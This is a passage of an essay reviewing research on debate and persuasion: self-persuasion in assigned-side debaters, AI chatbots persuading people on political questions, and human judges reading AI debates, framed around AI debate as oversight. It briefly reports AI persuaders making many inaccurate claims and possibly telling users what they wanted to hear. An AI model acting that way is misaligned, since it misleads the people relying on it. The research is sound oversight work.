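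The effect of watching a debate on votes seems to depend on how much voters already know. In Sierra Leone, where many voters knew little about the parliamentary candidates, Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2020) arranged public screenings of debates between candidates. Viewers learned about the candidates and their policies, and the screenings influenced how people voted. Le Pennec and Pons (2023) examined 56 televised debates, mostly in rich countries where campaigns get heavy news coverage, and found no effect on which candidate people chose.

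The contrast resembles the one between tax sharing and the airport in New Haven. People who have already heard most of the arguments have less to gain from hearing them again, whether they take part or watch. That is encouraging for AI debate, which is most useful when the judge knows little about the question and the debaters know a lot.

Being able to answer back can still make a difference. Sandefur and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wantchekon and colleagues assigned some congressional candidates in the Philippines to give out information and make promises, and others to present the same policies at town-hall meetings where voters could respond. The meetings won the candidates more votes and changed how much voters supported the policies. Voters may have responded this way because they understood the policies better, but they may also have liked being consulted.

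### A chatbot instead of a weekend

Talking to an AI model costs far less than running a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared their effects on opinion. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including America in One Room, on subjects such as taxes, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people online. Three quarters of them discussed some of the proposals with one of six AI models current in 2025, while a control group talked to the same models about travel.

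The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern in the control group, so merely using a chatbot or answering the survey twice doesn't explain the result.

Both groups were participants, so the experiment can't show what a reader would have gained. But it suggests that the direction of change in a deliberative poll doesn't depend entirely on the people in the room. The chatbot users never met the other citizens or heard the expert panels, yet their opinions tended to move the same way, probably because they came across some of the same considerations. Readers could also find those considerations in a transcript.

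The chats didn't bring the political parties closer. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on the proposals about American politics fell by 0.31 points out of 10. With the chats, it grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. A participant in Dallas had to listen to people who really held the opposing view. Someone reading a transcript would at least see the opposing arguments, but could skip them more easily.

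## Do the debaters themselves move toward the truth?

Debaters who have to argue for an assigned answer can't change their minds halfway through a discussion and say so, as the citizens in Dallas and the students who advised Mr. G. could. But if people learn most from an argument by taking part in it, debaters should still learn a lot. Two debaters who start with the same beliefs should also finish with similar ones, because they have both heard the whole argument. University debating competitions are a good test of this because the organisers assign sides at random.

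### Fifteen minutes of preparation

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. Most were students, and on average they had been debating for more than two years. In each debate, two teams of two people speak for a motion and two teams of two speak against it. The debaters learn the motion and their side, prepare for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour.

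The researchers measured debaters' factual beliefs, their confidence in the case for the motion, and how they split money between two charities. For the motion that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, one factual question asked how likely it was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of travel without border checks. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion. A confidence question asked how likely it was that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. The question excluded the debaters' own room, so their answers reflected confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Debaters also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

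Debaters who answered the factual and confidence questions more accurately had a better chance of winning a cash prize, so pretending to hold a belief could cost them money. The prize was 30 euros at in-person competitions and either 5 or 50 euros online.

Before the debaters knew the motions, those who would later argue for and against them gave the same answers to the factual questions on average. By the end of the 15 minutes, the two sides' average answers differed.

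| Measure | Gap between sides after preparation | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case (online competitions) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The first row shows that after preparing, people arguing for a motion thought the facts that suited it were 7.2 percentage points more likely than people arguing against it did. An hour of hearing the other side narrowed this gap by only about 2 points, and the other two gaps grew slightly. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the study had only a 79% chance of detecting even a halving of the factual gap, so the debates may have brought the two sides somewhat closer on the facts.

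The confidence gap widened from about 7 points to 8 at the online competitions, the only ones where the researchers asked this question after the debate. The American Economic Association's *Digging into an argument* (2022) describes the gap as widening from 6 points to 8, but roughly half of that increase comes from comparing different sets of competitions.

Schwardmann and colleagues call the effect self-persuasion. It is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and confidence. Across the three measures, it is around a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. The factual gap was still about 80% as large on the second day of the online competitions, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on it. The more experienced half of the debaters had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the less experienced half, but both halves were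 equally biased about the strength of their case. The competitions' adjudicators, who are mostly experienced debaters, predicted all this but overestimated the factual gap by about a third.

### Who was closer to the truth?

The organisers assigned the sides at random, so neither side had better information to begin with. The 7-point gap between them after preparation doesn't show which side was wrong, but it came from the assignment, which is no evidence about what UK citizens said in a survey.

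The adjudicators at the online competitions answered the same factual questions before the debates but had no side to defend, so their answers provide a rough check on accuracy. Those answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize on average, compared with about 65% for the debaters. Under the payment formula, anyone who answered "50%" to every question would have had a 75% chance. Both groups were therefore overconfident on questions they knew little about, the debaters more so. The adjudicators may also have known more from the start, and the comparison doesn't cover what the debaters learned in the following hour.

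Debating did seem to reduce disagreement along political lines. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion rated factual claims that supported it 4.6 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Debaters' charitable giving also became less political. These estimates are imprecise, and the two factual ones each have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the fall is only suggestive.

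Schwardmann and colleagues explain the contrast by pointing out that debaters spend the hour arguing for their assigned side. A left-wing student assigned to defend looser labour laws keeps repeating the case for them, which sustains the bias from the assignment, but nothing in the debate sustains the bias from the student's politics. If this explanation is right, debaters do take in what they hear, but mainly where believing it doesn't get in the way of winning.

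### Why people come to believe what they argue

Psychologists had been studying this effect since the 1950s, mostly by comparing people who argued for a position with people who only heard or read the arguments. In one of the first experiments, Janis and King (1954) asked people how many commercial cinemas would still be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when scientists would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some had to argue aloud for an answer the researchers had chosen, while others received the same arguments passively. According to Joseph's summary in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* (1970), the speakers changed their opinions more than the others on two of the three topics.

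The effect doesn't come simply from saying the words. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) describe work by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery.

In a later experiment by Janis and Mann (1965), smokers either acted out an emotional scene about the consequences of smoking or listened to a recording of someone else's session. Those who acted changed their smoking and their attitudes more. This is close to the matched-reader design, though hardly a debate. The change was towards something true, but the cinema experiment would have worked the same way with any number the researchers picked. The same process can persuade someone who argues for a false answer or a true one.

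*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) listed five explanations psychologists had given for why people come to believe a case they argue. People preparing a case may notice and remember the arguments that support it. They may search for those arguments and neglect the rest, which psychologists call biased scanning. They may trust an argument more because they thought of it themselves. They may be unusually good at convincing themselves, because they know best which reasons they find convincing. Or they may feel uncomfortable saying something they don't believe, and relieve the discomfort by starting to believe it.

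Festinger and Carlsmith had tested the last explanation, known as cognitive dissonance. They had male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Those who got $1 for the lie gave an average of 1.35, those who got $20 gave −0.05, and those who hadn't lied gave −0.45. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, so the better-paid students had less discomfort to resolve. A competitive debater also has an obvious reason for saying things they don't believe, so dissonance is a less likely explanation for what happened at the competitions.

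Schwardmann and colleagues examined biased scanning directly by asking debaters how many arguments they had thought of for each side. After preparing, the average debater had almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for about 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that nothing else affected both the arguments debaters thought of and their beliefs. Even so, the debaters seem to have overlooked that they had more arguments for their own side because they had gone looking for them.

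### An assignment can also make people fairer

Greenwald's own experiment points to a less discouraging possibility. He asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialised, then told each to prepare to write essays for one side. Before writing, they judged whether each of ten statements, five for each side, was a valid point. Greenwald scored their judgements from −10 (accepting every statement for general education and rejecting every statement against it) to +10 (the reverse).

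Among students who expected to write an essay defending their own view, supporters of general and specialised education were about 8 points apart in how they judged the same statements. The gap was about 5.4 points among 48 other students who had no essay to write, and only 1.7 points, indistinguishable from zero, among students who expected to argue against their own view. Having to argue for the other side apparently made them take its arguments seriously.

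The students never wrote the essays, yet on a final questionnaire their opinions leaned towards the side they had expected to defend. The debaters' beliefs had likewise shifted before anyone gave a speech. Greenwald couldn't tell whether the students' lean came from the assignment itself, from silently rehearsing their essays, or from the statements they had read with the assignment in mind.

Being assigned a side could therefore help or harm a debater's judgement, depending on what the debater already believes. It may make people who already believe the assigned answer even less willing to hear objections, though Greenwald thought his evidence for this was inconclusive. People who believe the opposite may consider the assigned answer more fairly than they otherwise would. That could be another reason the political differences shrank at the competitions, where many people were arguing against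 their own politics.

### When arguing has no advantage

Several experiments found that people who argued for a position changed their views no more than people who read about it. On the third of Janis and King's topics, the speakers and the passive group changed their estimates by about the same amount, although the speakers who changed theirs tended to be more confident in the new ones.

Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing–Attitude-Change Relationship*, expected people busy making a case to have less opportunity to think of objections to it. In two experiments, students either improvised an argument against their own view (a speech in one experiment, a letter in the other) or only read the material. The students who improvised changed their attitudes no more than the readers did, and they tended to come up with more objections.

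Improvising had an advantage only when Little told students to think of counterarguments. He suggested that role-playing may work better only if people believe the person asking them to do it means no harm. He was partly guessing, after his predictions had failed. His suggestion also doesn't fit easily with debating competitions, where everyone knows the assignment is random and nobody is trying to convert them.

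The people who improvise most don't always change their attitudes most. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* reports that people with a strong need for approval tended to improvise when giving a speech against their own view, but that people with a weak need for approval changed their attitudes more, both immediately and two weeks later.

Greenwald suspected that familiarity was another limit. A person can judge a new argument fairly, but may already have an answer ready for one they have heard many times. Similarly, discussion among the New Haven voters had a clearer effect on the obscure tax question than on the airport, which they had been reading about all year.

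Where arguing has an advantage over passive learning, that advantage may last. Greenwald cites Watts (1967), who compared active with passive participation, as evidence that opinions people have argued for persist longer than opinions they have taken in passively. This would help a teacher who wants students to remember something true, but any false belief a debater picks up from spending an hour defending a wrong answer may also last longer.

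### Experts who choose their own side

Competitive debaters have an incentive not to agree. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Schwardmann suggests that avoiding self-persuasion "may require a more collaborative approach to arrive at the truth". Researchers have tried this with adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter.

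The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised a debate on the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants included specialists who were concerned about the risk and sceptics who were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Nobody had assigned them their views, and their task was to understand the disagreement rather than to win.

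Neither camp moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

This is in some ways a harder test of discussion than the student debates, because the participants were well informed and had far longer than an hour. It's also unfair in one respect, because people who have thought about AI risk for years have probably already heard the other side's main arguments. Perfect reasoners who started with the same prior would still have converged, but the participants seem to have started with very different ideas about how quickly the world changes. Nobody will know for a long time which side was closer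 to the truth.

A debate about the origin of COVID-19 shows that debaters and their audience can respond differently to the same arguments. Saar Wilf, who founded Rootclaim, a company that calculates probabilities for controversial claims, bet $100,000 that the virus had come from a laboratory. Peter Miller bet that it had spread naturally from animals. After a long debate, two judges with scientific training both decided for Miller in early 2024. Rootclaim still held that a laboratory leak was more likely, and Miller had no reason to change his mind. Scott Alexander, a blogger who followed the debate, wrote that he had gone from close to even odds to 90% in favour of a natural origin.

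This is only one debate, and someone who stakes $100,000 on an answer is unlikely to abandon it. The judges' verdict also doesn't prove where the virus came from. But the debate gave two judges enough to decide and changed at least one outsider's view considerably, even though the debaters didn't change their minds. Whether the debaters changed their minds is therefore a poor measure of what this debate could teach.

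### Learning an argument without accepting it

A debater might reply that a question about probabilities doesn't measure most of what they learned. They may now understand the strongest objection to their position, know which of their own claims are too weak to defend, and be able to explain exactly where the two sides disagree.

The competitions offer some support for this. At the online events, debaters could think of an average of 6.4 arguments before the debate and 7.7 after it. Arguments against the position they had just defended rose from 2.8 to 3.5, which was slightly more than half of the increase. Their lists became more balanced, as the share of arguments on their own side fell from 57% to 54.5%, but their beliefs about the facts hardly converged.

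When participants in the AI risk project considered the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate of severe harm from AI was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was apparently about timing, which the project's headline estimates don't show. An outsider trying to understand the dispute could find that more useful than a small change in either group's estimate for 2100.

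Still, counting arguments is a weak measure of understanding. The debaters reported the numbers themselves, and they may have included some arguments because they were easy to rebut. A better test would ask debaters and readers to write down the best case for each side, then have judges rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. Readers might do rather well, since the transcript contains everything the opponent said. Debaters had to plan a reply while listening, which may help them examine an argument closely but may also make them listen mainly for its weak points.

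### What to compare a judge with

An assigned debater's change of belief is a poor standard for how much a judge learns. Much of the change happens before the exchange begins, so it can't measure what the exchange teaches. It also depends on which side the debater was assigned. Suppose two debaters start out 50% sure that a claim is true, and after the debate the defender is at 53% and the attacker is at 47%. A judge who goes from 50% to 70% has a reader's share of about 670% compared with the defender and about −670% compared with the attacker. Averaging the two debaters' changes doesn't help, because the average is zero and the share can't be calculated.

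Debaters, unlike judges, may also have a reason to believe their own side even when it is wrong, because sincerity could make them more persuasive and help them win. Schwardmann and colleagues found weak evidence that adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to speakers whose beliefs already favoured their assigned side.

In the hidden-text setting, what the debaters know still limits how well the judge can do, whether or not the debate changes the debaters' own minds. But to measure what a reader loses by not taking part, a participant who has no side to defend and can believe whatever the arguments support is a better comparison than a debater who was assigned a side.

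## Is talking with a persuader more effective than reading what it has to say?

People who chat with an AI model about a political question take part in the discussion but have no assigned side to defend. Several research teams have had some people chat with a model meant to change their minds, while others read a short argument written by a model. The readers couldn't object or ask for evidence, so the difference between the two groups gives some idea of what readers miss.

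### A conversation against 200 words

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, from three experiments with adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for a particular position on it. They had to take between two and ten turns, and on average took seven in nine minutes.

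In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word message instead. GPT-4o wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-4.5 in the other, both among OpenAI's most advanced models at the time. The table shows how many points further people moved than a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

| Model and timing | Written message | Conversation | Message as a share of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
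| GPT-4o, straight afterwards | 6.05 | 8.80 | 69% |
| GPT-4.5, straight afterwards | 6.9 | 10.5 | 66% |
| GPT-4o, one month later | 3.00 | 3.17 | 95% |

Immediately afterwards, readers' opinions had shifted about two thirds as far as those of people who had a conversation. In a direct comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation shifted opinions more than reading did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. They describe the GPT-4o difference as a 41% advantage, though calculating it from their own figures gives between 45% and 49%. The GPT-4.5 difference is a 52% advantage.

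These shares are much higher than the 39% that St. Jean found for people who read the transcript of a group discussion about risk. One reason may be that a person chatting with an AI isn't sitting with four other people who all lean the same way. The percentages also aren't strictly a reader's share, because nobody in the reading group saw a conversation, so the two groups didn't get the same words.

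A month later, about 95% of conversation's advantage over reading had disappeared. The drop was statistically significant, but each one-month estimate has a margin of error of 1 to 1.5 points, so the true share lost could be well below 95%. If the result holds up, most of the extra persuasion from talking is temporary.

The rest of the effect may not last much longer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again five to ten months after they had chatted with newer models. By then, the effect of those chats had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

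### Two studies that found no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total. GPT-4 was used to try to persuade them about immigration or about whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. People read a general message, read a message tailored to details such as their age and politics, or had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. These attempts moved people's views by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the conversation did no better than the general message.

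This contradicts the British result less than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. If conversation had the same proportional advantage as in the British experiments, it would have added between 1 and 2 points here, so they could easily have missed it. The chats also lasted a few minutes at most.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, did more to keep the arguments the same across groups. Participants in the United States rated a statement about reducing immigration on a seven-point scale, and the aim was to move them towards the middle. Some chatted with GPT-4o, and others with a person from the opposite side of the issue, who would earn $1 for changing the participant's mind. The rest read a list of ten arguments, five for each side, which GPT-4o and the human persuaders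 had also received.

Walter reports that polarisation fell by roughly 10 percentage points in all three groups. It fell most among the readers and least among people who chatted with another person, where the fall could have been chance. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. After adjustment for starting opinions and some other characteristics, both chat groups ended about 0.13 steps further from the middle of the scale than the readers, but this result was only borderline.

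There was no untreated group, so some of the 10-point fall may have nothing to do with persuasion. Walter had excluded people who started in the middle, and extreme answers tend to become milder in a second survey anyway. The paid persuaders also moved towards the middle, about as much as the people they were trying to persuade. This is a reason to trust the comparison between groups more than the 10-point fall, but it doesn't prove that the fall was an artefact, because the persuaders had read the arguments too.

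### What else changes when people talk

Most people could read a 200-word message in about a minute. In a nine-minute conversation, they spend more time, encounter more claims, get replies to what they say, and probably pay closer attention. Any of these differences could explain the extra persuasion.

The number of claims is one of the easier differences to examine. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade in different ways, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or presenting lots of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The extra claims may not have caused this, because an instruction to use facts can also change other things about a conversation.

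Even if the estimate is right, extra claims probably don't explain the whole gap in the 2025 experiments. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which would be worth 1.7 points at 0.30 points each. That is less than the 2.94-point gap for GPT-4o, even if the written message contained no claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, but to explain the gaps fully, they would have had to make 10 to 12 more claims in conversation than in the message.

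Knowing about the person seems to help a persuader even less. In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models what people had said about the issue beforehand, or trained models on conversations that came with details such as age and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages did no better than general ones.

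However, having someone's age and party in advance is different from answering their objection. Suppose Priya doubts that a new railway would cut traffic because the last one didn't. A model can't predict that objection from her being 34 and voting Labour, but it can answer once she raises it in conversation. Both groups in the personalisation comparison had conversations, so Priya could have raised her objection in either. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of advance information, and the effect of answering objections could be much larger.

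People don't seem to persuade themselves just because an AI lets them talk. Argyle and colleagues also tried motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the model asked questions and reflected people's answers back to them without adding arguments. They had expected it to work best, but it was often the weakest method. In the British experiments, models that drew out people's views before arguing were less persuasive than models with no particular strategy.

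Walter's results also suggest that content matters more than format. GPT-4o's chats covered a median of four of the ten listed arguments and the human chats two, while the readers saw all ten. People said the AI chat was more enjoyable than the text and dealt better with their individual concerns, yet it didn't change their opinions more than the text did. Perhaps being able to talk helped them, but hearing fewer arguments cancelled this out.

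However, Walter also found that within the AI chats, each additional argument was associated with less movement towards the middle. Walter suggests that the later arguments added little new information and may have annoyed people. But GPT-4o may have made more arguments to the people who were hardest to convince, which could explain the finding even if the arguments put no one off.

### Making the AI say less

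The 2026 experiments changed the amount of information more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI models averaged 294 words and wrote them almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

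| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each message | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
| Change in opinion, compared with control | about 14 points | about 10 points |

Restricting the AI's words reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, even though people could reply just as often. It then did no better than the debaters, who by that point had received about eight hours of coaching on how to compete with it. In the 2025 experiments, the effect was about a third smaller when people read a message instead of having a conversation. The similarity is partly coincidence, since the models and topics differed, but taking away most of an AI's words can apparently weaken it about as much as taking away the conversation.

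Restricting the AI removed claims, but it also meant that people had to wait for replies, enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7 points out of 100, while ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12. Information was therefore the largest loss that people noticed.

Removing 25 claims led to a smaller loss than the 7.5 points predicted by the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim. Later claims in a conversation probably add less than earlier ones, because people have already heard the best ones or have stopped keeping track.

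All this is fairly encouraging for transcript readers. The AI writes about 1,900 words in an unrestricted conversation, and a transcript reader would see every claim in them, whereas readers in the 2025 experiments got only 200 words. If people are persuaded mainly by claims, transcript readers should change their views more than two thirds as much as participants do. If people are persuaded mainly by replies to their own objections, the extra text will help much less, because it answers someone else's. Readers may also skim the transcript, since nobody expects them to reply.

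### Seeing someone else give in

Unlike a written message, a transcript shows another person's reaction to the argument. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested how much such a reaction matters in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. They had an AI model try to persuade 480 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of these groups it was persuaded in the third turn, and in the other it never was.

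When Yuu accepted the argument, people's own acceptance of it jumped in the same turn, but there was no such jump when Yuu kept resisting. By the end, people whose Yuu had kept resisting had changed their attitudes by 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, than people who had talked to the persuader without Yuu. People whose Yuu had accepted the argument didn't change their attitudes significantly more than people without Yuu. The clearest effect of adding Yuu was therefore that the persuader became less effective when Yuu stayed sceptical.

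The people in this experiment were participants because they chatted with both AIs. Sasaki and Inaba also describe research on people who only watched. Kaneko, Iwasaki and Nakanishi (2019) found that watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did, so the onlookers' share was above 100%. Being the target of persuasion can make people defensive, and onlookers may feel less need to resist, but this is a guess.

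A reader could therefore be persuaded partly by seeing someone else give in. This shouldn't matter much in a static debate between two AI systems, because neither debater is supposed to concede. It could matter in the transcript of an interactive debate like those Michael and colleagues ran, where the judge states a probability in every round, so a new reader would see which way the judge was leaning and might follow.

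### The experiment with recorded chats

None of these experiments on AI persuasion used a matched-reader design, so they leave open how much of conversation's advantage a transcript preserves.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that dialogues with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and their conversations are public. Researchers could have a new person who believes the same theory about as strongly read each conversation, then compare the two people's changes in belief. This wouldn't be a perfect matched-reader experiment, because the two people weren't randomly assigned to talk or read. A new experiment could include random assignment.

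Conspiracy beliefs would be a good test of how much it matters that replies fit the person. Two people can believe the moon landings were fake for different reasons, one because the flag seems to wave and the other because the photographs show no stars. A chat with the first person might be mostly about the flag. If replies to a person's own reasons matter most, reading that chat should do little to change the second person's mind, while a reader who also worried about the flag should be persuaded almost as much as the participant. If the amount of information matters most, both readers should change their minds a fair amount.

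The experiment would also need to account for readers seeing the participant's reactions. One group could read the full chat and another could read it without the participant's messages, much as Catchpole cut the listener's words from her recordings. The shortened version might be harder to follow, but it would show whether readers were responding to the AI's arguments or to seeing someone accept them.

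### Persuasive claims are often false

Most of these experiments measured opinions on political questions with no agreed right answer, so a larger change of opinion doesn't mean that someone learned more. If the persuader is wrong, a reader who moves 6 points toward the persuader's view has done better than a participant who moves 9. Being persuaded a third less could therefore help or hurt a judge who has to reach the right verdict, depending on whether the persuader is right.

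In the 2025 study, the changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

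The false claims don't seem to have made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly further but it didn't become more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of good ones.

People in the 2026 experiments weren't good at noticing when an AI persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with whether people thought the AI had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so it is a poor measure of what they learned. Being able to ask questions doesn't seem to have protected them, even though anyone who doubted a claim could have asked the AI for its source.

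Readers might do better, since they can stop and look something up without keeping anyone waiting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. But readers are unlikely to check a claim they have no reason to doubt, and none of these persuaders faced an opponent who could have pointed out their false claims.

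## How much do human judges learn when they can only read the debate?

Two early experiments found that written debates didn't help people, even though adding an opponent should leave a reader better informed and not just more convinced.

### Short arguments about long stories

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer that had tempted earlier readers. Freelance writers read the story, argued for one of the answers in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short quotations as support. When a judge chose the answer they had defended, they earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

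The quotations helped judges answer correctly, but adding the arguments did not help them further. The judges were 194 people from an online work site, who had 90 seconds per question. They sometimes saw only the story, sometimes the story and the quotations, and sometimes the story, the quotations and both arguments. On the half or so of the questions whose wrong answers had been tested most thoroughly, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The order was the same on the other questions.

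In a survey afterwards, judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't. Whether they had read the arguments made no clear difference to accuracy. Of the 91 who answered, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges slightly favoured longer arguments, although arguments for right answers were not longer than those for wrong ones.

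Parrish and colleagues suspected the format was the problem, because the writers had worked independently and neither argument pointed out the other's weaknesses. Lack of time was a less likely explanation, since judges in a pilot did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120.

In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers paid writers to attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, picked for their accuracy in a trial run, now had five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. With the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the arguments and replies as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward caution, the error rate was about 13% with or without the arguments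 and replies. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

Members of the team graded a sample of the replies and found that at least 85% clearly answered the argument they were attacking, with an average grade above 7 out of 10, so poor writing doesn't explain the result. But the replies defending wrong answers scored 7.1, close to the 7.9 for those defending right ones. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, also had two defensible answers, and debate couldn't show a reader which one the test counted as correct.

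The judges' access to the story was probably a bigger problem. In one question about an alien ship that had captured some people, the wrong answer was that the ship was taking them to bounty hunters. The opposing debater made the strong point that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge with the text can find this by searching for the phrase. When judges can get the evidence themselves, the debaters have only a small advantage in knowledge, and a debate adds little. Michael and colleagues later hid the story from judges who could question the debaters, and found that debate then did better than consultancy.

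### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues gave people questions they couldn't look up. They wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image versions of biological molecules, very fast supercomputers and supersonic aircraft. One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one is that the government supported exploratory research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

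Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was at most about 600 words. The side with the false statement also had to defend a broader falsehood, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers added this rule because a model trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreeing with its opponent. The rule may also have made the readers' task easier, since a skilled liar would normally choose the smallest lie that would win.

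The judges were English speakers from an online recruitment site. They first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence, read the debate and answered again. After exclusions, the five human experiments yielded 507 decisions.

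In the main comparison, 92 judges only read a debate, while 80 took part by questioning a single consultant, which defended the wrong answer half the time. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| | Read a debate | Questioned a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 people | 16 of 39 people |
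| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 people | 18 of 41 people |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The people who questioned a consultant changed their minds more often than the debate readers (43% against 25%) and ended up more confident, but they were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. The debate readers corrected about a third of their wrong answers and gave up only about a tenth of their right ones. The questioners heard only one side, however, so this doesn't show that reading is better than taking part.

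The debate readers also started about 10 points lower, which left them more room to improve. If a quarter of them had changed their answers at random, about 14 would have gone from wrong to right and about 10 from right to wrong, a net gain of 4. The actual net gain was 15, so most of the improvement must have come from something in the debates.

AI models that judged the same debates without assigned beliefs did not consistently benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already.

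### How much of the gap did reading close?

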